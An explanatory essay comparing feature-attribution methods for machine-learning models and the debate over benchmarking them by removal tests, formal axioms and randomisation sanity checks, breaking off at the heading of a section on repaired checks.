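# Comparing feature-attribution methods when their use is not known in advance

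## What attribution methods compute and why their use matters

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and scores each feature of the input by its importance to the model's output. The features might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review, or the columns of a loan application. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

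Dozens of these methods exist, and two of them often rank the features of the same prediction differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that differ between methods and that users rarely see. Researchers compare the methods in benchmarks, usually without specifying how the scores will be used, and they disagree about whether such comparisons can guide later users. That debate is easier to follow with an understanding of what the methods compute.

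### What goes in and what comes out

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a model f that turns n numbers into one, such as the probability that a photo shows a dog. Given an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a reference input x′, an attribution is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to f(x). A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so it gets 10,000 scores. A classifier has a separate output for each class, and the user has to pick which one to explain, so the same photo can have one saliency map for "dog" and another for "cat".

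The reference input is there because blame involves a comparison. When people call something a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it, and Sundararajan and colleagues use the reference input to represent that absence. For an image, it might be all black. Not every method uses one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) distinguish local methods, which depend only on the model's behaviour near x, from methods that also depend on its behaviour at a reference input or a distribution of reference inputs, which may be far from x.

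### Ten methods

The gradient method scores a feature by the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed it for image classifiers, where a single backward pass through the network computes the slope for every pixel. Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the feature's value. The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the output.

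Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. *SmoothGrad* (2017) produced sharper maps this way and conjectured that the speckle comes from noisy gradients.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows the straight line from the reference input to the actual input and collects the slope along the way:

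IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at between 20 and 300 points on the line. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A drawback of the formula is that a feature with the same value in the input and the reference input gets a score of zero, whatever the model does with it. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of X-rays, where black pixels can indicate a fracture. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients would mark the fracture as unimportant. Expected Gradients, also called Gradient SHAP, avoids relying on one reference input by averaging Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs drawn from the training data.

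SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with every feature absent and adds the features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. With d features there are 2ᵈ subsets to evaluate, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, so for most models software estimates the average from a sample. Versions of SHAP differ in how they replace absent features. Some draw values from the data without regard to the other features, while others draw only values that fit the features already present. These versions give different scores when features are correlated.

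Three more methods use only the model's outputs, which suits a user who can reach the model only through someone else's web page. Occlusion replaces one patch of the input with a value such as grey and scores the patch by how far the output falls. RISE applies many random masks to an image and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME also switches features off at random, but then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.

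Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where in the image the filter responded. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map, and averages that gradient over all positions to get one weight per map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results, and keeps only the positive values. This gives a blurry heatmap, which the software stretches to the size of the image.

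### One prediction, two correct scores

A model with a single feature can show why these methods disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. They explain the input x = 2 relative to the reference input x = 0.

At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0. Gradient × Input is therefore also 0, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Integrated Gradients multiplies the distance between the reference input and x, which is 2, by the average slope between them. The slope is 1 over the first half of that distance and 0 over the second half, so the average is ½ and the score is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). Occlusion with a replacement value of 0 also gives 1. SmoothGrad's score depends on how much noise the user adds. It is about 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 0.16 with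 a standard deviation of 1, because more noise moves x back to where the slope is 1 more often.

Sundararajan and colleagues count the zero gradient as a defect because the feature alone accounts for the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1, and they hold that any such feature must get a nonzero score. But the zero also correctly measures the effect of a small change to x from 2, which leaves the output unchanged.

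Suppose x is an applicant's savings and f is the bank's score for her. The right number is 0 if she wants to know whether saving a little more would raise her score, and 1 if an auditor wants to know how much her savings contributed to it, compared with an applicant who has none. If the applicant were given the auditor's number, she would save more money without raising her score.

The choice of reference input matters just as much. If the reference input is 1 instead of 0, Integrated Gradients also gives 0. Sarpong and Commey give a two-feature example, f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, each feature gets ½; with (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit. Methods can also disagree when they share a reference input. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with reference input (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number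 along the line between the two inputs and therefore sets the output. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly, since neither feature raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, acknowledged that a preference between these two results is partly subjective.

### What people want the scores for

A downstream task is whatever someone does with the explanation. The literature keeps coming back to a handful:

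- Debugging, where a developer looks for the cause of a model's errors.
- Finding spurious features, which the model uses but should not. The standard example is a watermark on an X-ray that the model takes as a sign of disease.
- Recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would change the decision. Would a higher credit score alter the predicted risk of default?
- Checking a single prediction, as when a doctor sees which part of a scan led to a diagnosis and decides whether to accept it.
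- Learning how a model behaves in general: what it can do, where it fails, whether it treats groups fairly, and sometimes what it has picked up about the world.

In some of these uses, a plausible but inaccurate explanation does harm. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials whose investigators wanted to know which eligibility criteria they could drop without changing the measured benefit of a treatment. The investigators read Shapley values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect. That reading is unsafe in general, since Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at such questions. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of methods for tabular data, adds automated decisions in regulated fields, where people may use attributions to contest a refusal, audit a system for fairness or satisfy a disclosure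 rule.

Users also want incompatible things. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people who used saliency methods or might use them. A computational biologist wanted maps that highlight few features, because colleagues would otherwise have to check hundreds of amino acids by hand. A developer of saliency methods wanted the opposite, fearing that a sparse map would hide a spurious feature. A radiologist was used to noise from medical imaging and did not mind it, but wanted the same map every time. These interviews show that such conflicts exist but not how common they are, because there were only nine and some were with the researchers' own contacts. Most of the eight interviewees who had experience with saliency methods had picked theirs because it was popular.

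Papers that propose methods still rarely name a task. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, observe that the intended use often goes unstated and that the research is often not motivated by the needs of actual users. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, find that researchers optimise narrow technical objectives but claim uses as broad as "trust" or "debugging", even though a method can't be tested for debugging in general.

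Chen and colleagues show what is needed to define a testable task. A data scientist has a model that detects objects in photos and worries that it reports a tennis racket whenever a photo contains a person. The task is then to detect a spurious correlation between two objects that often appear together, which is a different and easier problem than detecting reliance on objects that rarely appear together. Defining this task required knowledge of one user's model and data. The developer of a general method understandably lacks that knowledge, because someone who releases an attribution method as free software cannot know who will use it.

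### Scoring explanations without a task

When no task is given, only the explanation itself can be scored. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 17 methods with 20 metrics, which it groups under three criteria.

Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model relies on. Many of its metrics are removal tests, which delete features in order of score and track the model's output. Robustness is how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. One common metric is the largest change in the scores that any shift of the input within a small fixed radius can produce. Complexity is how many features the explanation spreads its scores over, a rough measure of how hard the explanation is to read.

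These criteria can conflict, even though each sounds desirable. If a model's behaviour changes abruptly between two similar inputs, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too, and a robustness metric will give it a lower score for that. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticises existing metrics on this ground, since they can penalise an attribution method for a weakness in the model. Klein and colleagues noticed a different problem with their complexity metrics, which rated Grad-CAM's heatmaps as more complex than most, although they look simpler and better localised. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a smooth blob counts as thousands of important features.

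How much people value each criterion also depends on the use. Liao and colleagues asked 35 researchers and data scientists, and 32 crowd workers with experience of investing, to rate twelve properties of explanations for several uses. Faithfulness came first overall. For improving a model, the experts rated faithfulness and robustness highest. For assessing what a model can do, the combined ratings were equal for ease of understanding, disclosure of uncertainty and disclosure of the explanation's own limits, and all three ranked above faithfulness. Brevity, the property closest to low complexity, ranked near the bottom. These ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and people may be wrong about what would help them.

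The alternative is to test what helps. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort evaluations into three levels by how close they are to real use. At the closest level, experts do the real task using the explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors, ideally against a comparison group who get explanations from a person.

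At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input to change the output. The lowest level involves no people, and a formula is used as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. All the metrics in Klein and colleagues' benchmark belong here. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this level most suitable once studies with people had validated the formula, but they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

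Most of the field works at the lowest level because it is inexpensive. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched a large database, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and could confirm a study with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because the search missed papers whose title and abstract did not mention such a study in the expected words. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, looked at 300 papers from leading conferences and found evaluations with users in about one in five. The true share for attribution methods is likely closer to one in five, which still leaves the large majority untested with people.

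Doshi-Velez and Kim said the key question at the middle level was how to judge an explanation without a specific goal to judge it by. They suggested a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, which researchers could use to work out what makes tasks alike and predict which method would suit a new one. They admitted that it would be expensive, since every cell needs a study in a real application. Four years later, Chen and colleagues drew the space between methods and uses as a cloud because there were no established connections to put there.

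### Five ways to compare

Researchers compare attribution methods in several ways. Many remove the features that a method scores highest and rank methods by how far the model's output falls. Others first require formal properties such as completeness, as well as scores that stay stable when the input changes slightly or the model is retrained. Some build data or models so that they know which features the model uses, then check whether a method finds them. Others show explanations to people and measure whether those people predict the model's behavior better, catch more of its mistakes or make better decisions. Some argue that all these rankings are premature because methods can't be ranked until the task is known.

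## The case for ranking methods by removing features

An explanation has to be true of the model, whatever its use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of American lenders, who must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Those have to be the reasons for the model's decision. If nearly every use requires this faithfulness, a developer who can't foresee the use can still rank methods by faithfulness.

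People are poor judges of faithfulness, because they tend to approve of maps that match their own reasoning. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that when a network relies on a spurious mark on an X-ray, a map that highlights the mark is correct, but a user would probably call it bad. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, similarly object to scoring maps against hand-drawn outlines of objects, because an outline marks what the network should use, which may differ from what it does use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, make a similar objection to testing maps on images with an irrelevant object pasted in, since the network may have learned to use that object.

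Researchers can instead experiment on the model. If a feature matters, removing it should change the output. This test requires no volunteers or labels, only the ability to run the model, so a researcher can apply it to any attribution method on thousands of inputs. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the masking method of that name, made this argument for the deletion and insertion tests, which have since become standard.

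### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test sorts the features from highest score to lowest. It then replaces them in that order with a fixed replacement value, such as black, and records the model's output after each step. The outputs form a curve, and the test result is the area under it. For N features, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define this area as an average:

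deletion = (1/N) × Σₖ f(x with its top k features replaced), for k = 1, …, N

Lower is better, because the output should fall quickly if the top features matter.

Take the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ at the input (3, 1, 1), where the output is 10. The gradient method gives the scores 2, 3 and 1, so the test removes x₂ first. Gradient × Input gives 6, 3 and 1, so the test removes x₁ first. With a replacement value of 0, the results are:

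| Method and order | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input: x₁, x₂, x₃ | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| Gradient: x₂, x₁, x₃ | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |

Deletion ranks Gradient × Input above the gradient. That ranking suits someone like the auditor in the savings example, but an applicant who wants to know which feature to raise should pick x₂, which the gradient puts first. So even on a linear model, deletion's ranking suits one use better than another. The ranking also depends on the value used to represent a missing feature. If the replacement value for x₁ were 2.5, removing x₁ would change the output by only 1, and deletion would rank the gradient higher. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion rankings in real networks also depend too much on the replacement value to be reliable.

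Insertion works in the opposite direction, starting from a blank or blurred input and restoring features from the highest score down. A larger area is better. In the example, Gradient × Input produces outputs of 6, 9 and 10, which average 8.33. The gradient produces 3, 9 and 10, which average 7.33, so Gradient × Input again ranks above the gradient.

A researcher can also remove the least relevant features first, in which case the output should stay steady until near the end. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed removing features in both orders and measuring the area between the two curves. Removing the least relevant features first adds nothing to deletion and insertion if all the tests use the same replacement value. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most relevant features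 first produces the same images as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order.

Deletion and insertion often rank different methods first on real images. The early steps of deletion leave most of the photograph intact, whereas the early steps of insertion leave the network with a few pixels on an empty background. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion for that reason. It also reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, where secondary details help the network recognise the object.

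### Text, and the size of the scores

For text, researchers more often use two tests from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that select the words behind their answer. An attribution method can take part by submitting its top-scoring words. Call the selected words R and the model's probability for its original answer s. Then:

comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without R)

sufficiency = s(full text) − s(R alone)

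A good selection has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score. Suppose a model is 95% sure that "a dull, lifeless film" is a negative review, and 93% sure when either adjective is missing. If a method selects only "dull", its comprehensiveness is just 0.02, which is poor, because "lifeless" is enough to keep the prediction confident. If the model is also 93% sure when given "dull" alone, the same selection has an excellent sufficiency score of 0.02.

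Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the scores, so a method could multiply its top score by a thousand without changing the result. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests the numbers themselves. The researcher subtracts a random change I from the input. The scores φ predict that the output will fall by φ·I = φ₁I₁ + … + φₙIₙ, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

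infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

In the three-feature example, the gradient predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Suppose each trial sets one randomly chosen feature to 0. When that feature is x₁, Gradient × Input predicts a fall of 6 × 3 = 18, but the output falls by 6. The squared error is 144, and averaging over the three features gives an infidelity of 48. Infidelity thus reverses the ranking that deletion gave. This happens because the units differ: the formula uses effects per unit of change, while Gradient × Input gives total effects. Dividing its scores by the feature values would make the two methods identical here.

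Differences in units can't explain why removal tests disagree in a four-feature example by Shanklin and colleagues, because every feature goes from 1 to 0. The model's output is 20, and removing features 1 to 4 individually lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. An explanation with those scores has zero infidelity when the test removes one feature at a time. But when only its top two features, 1 and 2, are present, the output is 1. Features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other, so removing either one lowers the output only slightly, while removing both lowers it by 19. An explanation that ranks features 3 and 4 highest therefore scores best on comprehensiveness, and one that ranks 2 and 3 highest scores best on sufficiency. All three results are true of the model. A defender of removal tests can report all of them, but then there is no longer a single ranking.

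### Retraining the model

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's output may fall because the missing pixels mattered or because the picture is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the second effect can be large. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and most of the drop had come from the images being unlike the training data.

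Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The researcher uses an attribution method to score the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the top 10% in each image with the average colour. The researcher then trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. This is repeated at 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and the best method is the one whose removals reduce accuracy most. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on three image collections with 18 ways of scoring pixels. They also ran a variant that keeps the top pixels, which brought the total to 540 modified datasets, and trained five networks on each.

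The results on ImageNet were embarrassing for some popular methods:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random order and worse than an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. The two best methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, are variants of SmoothGrad, which itself did worse than a random order. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

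The drawback of retraining is that the researcher tests a different network from the one the method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They supported ROAR with an artificial dataset of 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative ones, which they took as the correct result.

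That experiment can instead be read as showing a limitation of ROAR. The 12 features contain the same noise as the other 4, so a fitted linear model will generally give them some weight to cancel it. The original model relied on them, so a faithful explanation should give them nonzero scores. A retrained model can find another way to cancel the noise, so ROAR measures what information is left in the data, which can differ from what the original model uses.

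Retraining models after removing features also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared 8 methods at 5 levels of removal with 3 repetitions, which required 120 training runs, too many for ImageNet. That paper used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and so did *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021).

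### What the shape of the mask reveals

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem with retraining. For example, a network might report whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and the test paints over it. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the painted patch, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

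They describe the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the picture after the test has filled the gaps:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term could cancel the second, but it is zero whenever the mask is plainly visible in the picture, as with a uniform filling.

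To see how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Random masks reveal nothing about the class, which may partly explain why random removal beat Integrated Gradients in ROAR.

Their replacement, remove-and-debias (ROAD), makes the gaps hard to find. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them at once. The filled pictures look more like ordinary ones, so the original network can process them without retraining. To check this, Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods with and without retraining. The rank correlation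 was 0.84 when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least relevant first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 with a uniform filling. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Rankings also became more consistent between the two removal orders.

ROAD does not remove every effect of the mask's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the attribution maps before testing them. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but the blurred maps may still be better, since smoothing a noisy estimate can make it more accurate. Their simplest experiment is stronger evidence of a problem because it involved no attribution method. They removed half of each photograph in a set of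 bird pictures and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' large lead may come from the shape of what they remove. Song and colleagues still consider ROAR and ROAD usable, provided that researchers report how smooth each method's maps are.

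Nieradzik and colleagues avoid blank pixels. They compute a tiny change to the whole image that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then undo it pixel by pixel in the order of their attribution scores. SmoothGrad ranked first of 16 methods, but they compute the change from the network's gradient, which may give gradient-based methods an advantage.

### What researchers use now

Plain deletion and insertion are still widely used. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports both for image models. *DEX-AR* (2026) and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adapt them to models that answer questions about images in words. There, the tests measure how probable the model's original response remains as parts of the input are removed. *Tracing the Evidence* also replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far. This makes the curves tidier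 but hides the upward jumps that Nieradzik and colleagues regard as a symptom of out-of-distribution inputs.

Domeniconi and colleagues also use ROAD. They tried several tests on worthless maps, including one with a score of 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. That map did well on Average Drop, an older test that multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses, but it did poorly on ROAD. Since ROAD depends only on how the pixels are ranked, they combined it with two measures that use the size of the scores. One is complexity, and the other checks whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image.

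### Methods built to pass the test

If low deletion and high insertion scores define a good map, a developer can legitimately optimise for them directly. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many established methods already minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of change to the input, and derives new methods by choosing other changes. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains a network to produce explanations that score well on faithfulness metrics. However, a method optimised this way may learn quirks of the metric.

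Schinagl and colleagues trained a network, AHA, to draw maps with low deletion and high insertion. Sorting pixels is an abrupt operation that gives a training algorithm nothing to follow, so they replaced it with a gradual approximation. They also ranked regions instead of single pixels, because a network that controls single pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier. They then compared AHA with two other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. MDA also optimises the metrics, but separately for each photograph, and takes about 14 seconds where AHA takes 0.016. TIS, which removes sets of image patches and records the effect, does not optimise them. Higher is better in every column:

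| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |

The other metrics confirm only part of the gains. On ROAD, AHA's large lead over TIS nearly disappears, and MDA falls behind TIS. MAS, a variant of insertion and deletion that takes the size of the scores into account, favours both optimised methods, but it closely resembles what they optimised. AHA and MDA also trace the outlines of objects better than TIS. This is weak evidence that AHA is faithful, because AHA produces its maps with the help of a separate, powerful vision model that may detect the outlines by itself.

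In the most awkward result, Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on a classifier it had not been trained for. It scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, higher than the 0.624 that MDA scored when optimised for the classifier being tested. Their explanation is that accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of an object. If so, a method can score well on ordinary photographs by finding the object, and a high score is little evidence that the method would reveal when a classifier relies on something unusual.

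In one test, Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and trained a classifier, which learned to use the circle. AHA, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Its maps shifted to the circle over up to five steps of further optimisation against the altered classifier. They show this in example pictures but do not report how often it works.

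## The case for requiring formal properties and stability

A poor result on a removal test could come from an unnatural input, a fault in the network or a fault in the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that separated these effects. They therefore turned to properties that a method should have on any model. If every use requires a property, a developer can reject the methods that lack it before knowing what the scores are for. Some of these properties follow from a method's formula, but others need an experiment, such as changing the network and checking that the scores change too.

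### Axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues propose these axioms for scores relative to a reference input:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference input differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Dummy: if the output never depends on a feature, that feature gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, whatever their internal structure.
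- Linearity: the scores for the model a·f₁ + b·f₂ are a times the scores for f₁ plus b times the scores for f₂.
- Completeness: as before, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The gradient fails sensitivity, as the savings example showed. So does Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and DeepLift avoid this problem by using finite differences instead of slopes to pass credit for the output back from layer to layer. But they violate implementation invariance, because the chain rule, which makes the gradient the same however a programmer writes the function, generally does not hold for finite differences.

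One way to find methods that satisfy the axioms is to move from the reference input to the actual input along some path, crediting each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. Integrated Gradients does this along a straight line, which splits the credit evenly in the earlier example of f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with reference input (0, 0). Other paths give different scores. If x₁ rises first, the output doesn't change, because x₂ is still 0. Raising x₂ then increases the output to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit.

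Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics, where the same mathematics describes how to share the cost of a project. The theorem shows that only these path methods and averages of them satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. A further requirement, symmetry, concerns two features that can be swapped without ever changing the output. They must get equal scores if their values equal each other in the input and also in the reference input. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always satisfies symmetry.

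The Shapley value satisfies it too, by averaging over every path that changes one feature at a time. Both methods therefore meet all the requirements, yet they give different attributions for min(x₁, x₂) (see the first section). Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that the Shapley value's paths pass through out-of-distribution inputs.

Not every use needs these axioms. Completeness helps when the output's numerical value matters, as when an insurer wants to divide a premium among a customer's characteristics. But the applicant who asked whether saving a little more would raise her score needed the answer 0, which sensitivity rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof about random guessing applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Implementation invariance is easier to defend, since most users care about what a model does with its inputs, not how its layers are arranged.

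### Randomising the network

An edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network, but its output can look much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed two tests, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, of whether a method's scores depend on the model and on what the model learned.

For the model check, they compute a map for a trained network. They then replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, compute the map again and measure how similar the two maps are. They continue down the network, one block of layers at a time, until all the weights are random. A variant randomises only one layer. Their measures of similarity include SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look, and the rank correlation between the two maps' scores.

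For the data check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps give no information about the relationship between images and labels. In their example of CT scans, an explanation that stayed the same when the diagnoses were randomised could not have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

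The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the model check, the maps from these two failing methods stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

When Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were applied to a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the heatmaps after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the reference input, so the image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the network computes. Someone who saw only the heatmap could mistake a random network's map for a trained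 network's.

### Does a failed check mean a bad method?

The correct maps for a random network and a trained one may be similar. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so even a random network will respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that came from a particular group of classes. A random network should not favour either photograph. For the trained network, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced maps that highlighted the espresso.

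Yona and Greenfeld found similar results when they added shapes to MNIST digits and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Their evidence, which is mainly example pictures, shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but not that it does so reliably on ordinary photographs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic flaw, which is that pure noise gets an excellent score. SSIM multiplies several terms, one of which is

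(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so this term is close to zero and the check counts the maps as very different. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why the gradient did well.

Randomising a network from the top also leaves much of it intact. Binder and colleagues write the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the unchanged lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If the output of h does not depend on the surface of a lake in the image, the model's output cannot depend on it either, whatever g is. A faithful attribution map must therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

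Strong signals from h also tend to remain strong. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of signals, the weaker group will contribute more to an active neuron at most about 3% of the time under random weights. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, even the output may barely change. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should then also stay similar to the original.

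Binder and colleagues also ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing patches with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored better than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. Given the problems with removal tests, that result alone doesn't show which test is wrong. The noise result is stronger evidence, because if noise improves a method's score, the check can't rank methods by quality. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check.

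### Repaired checks

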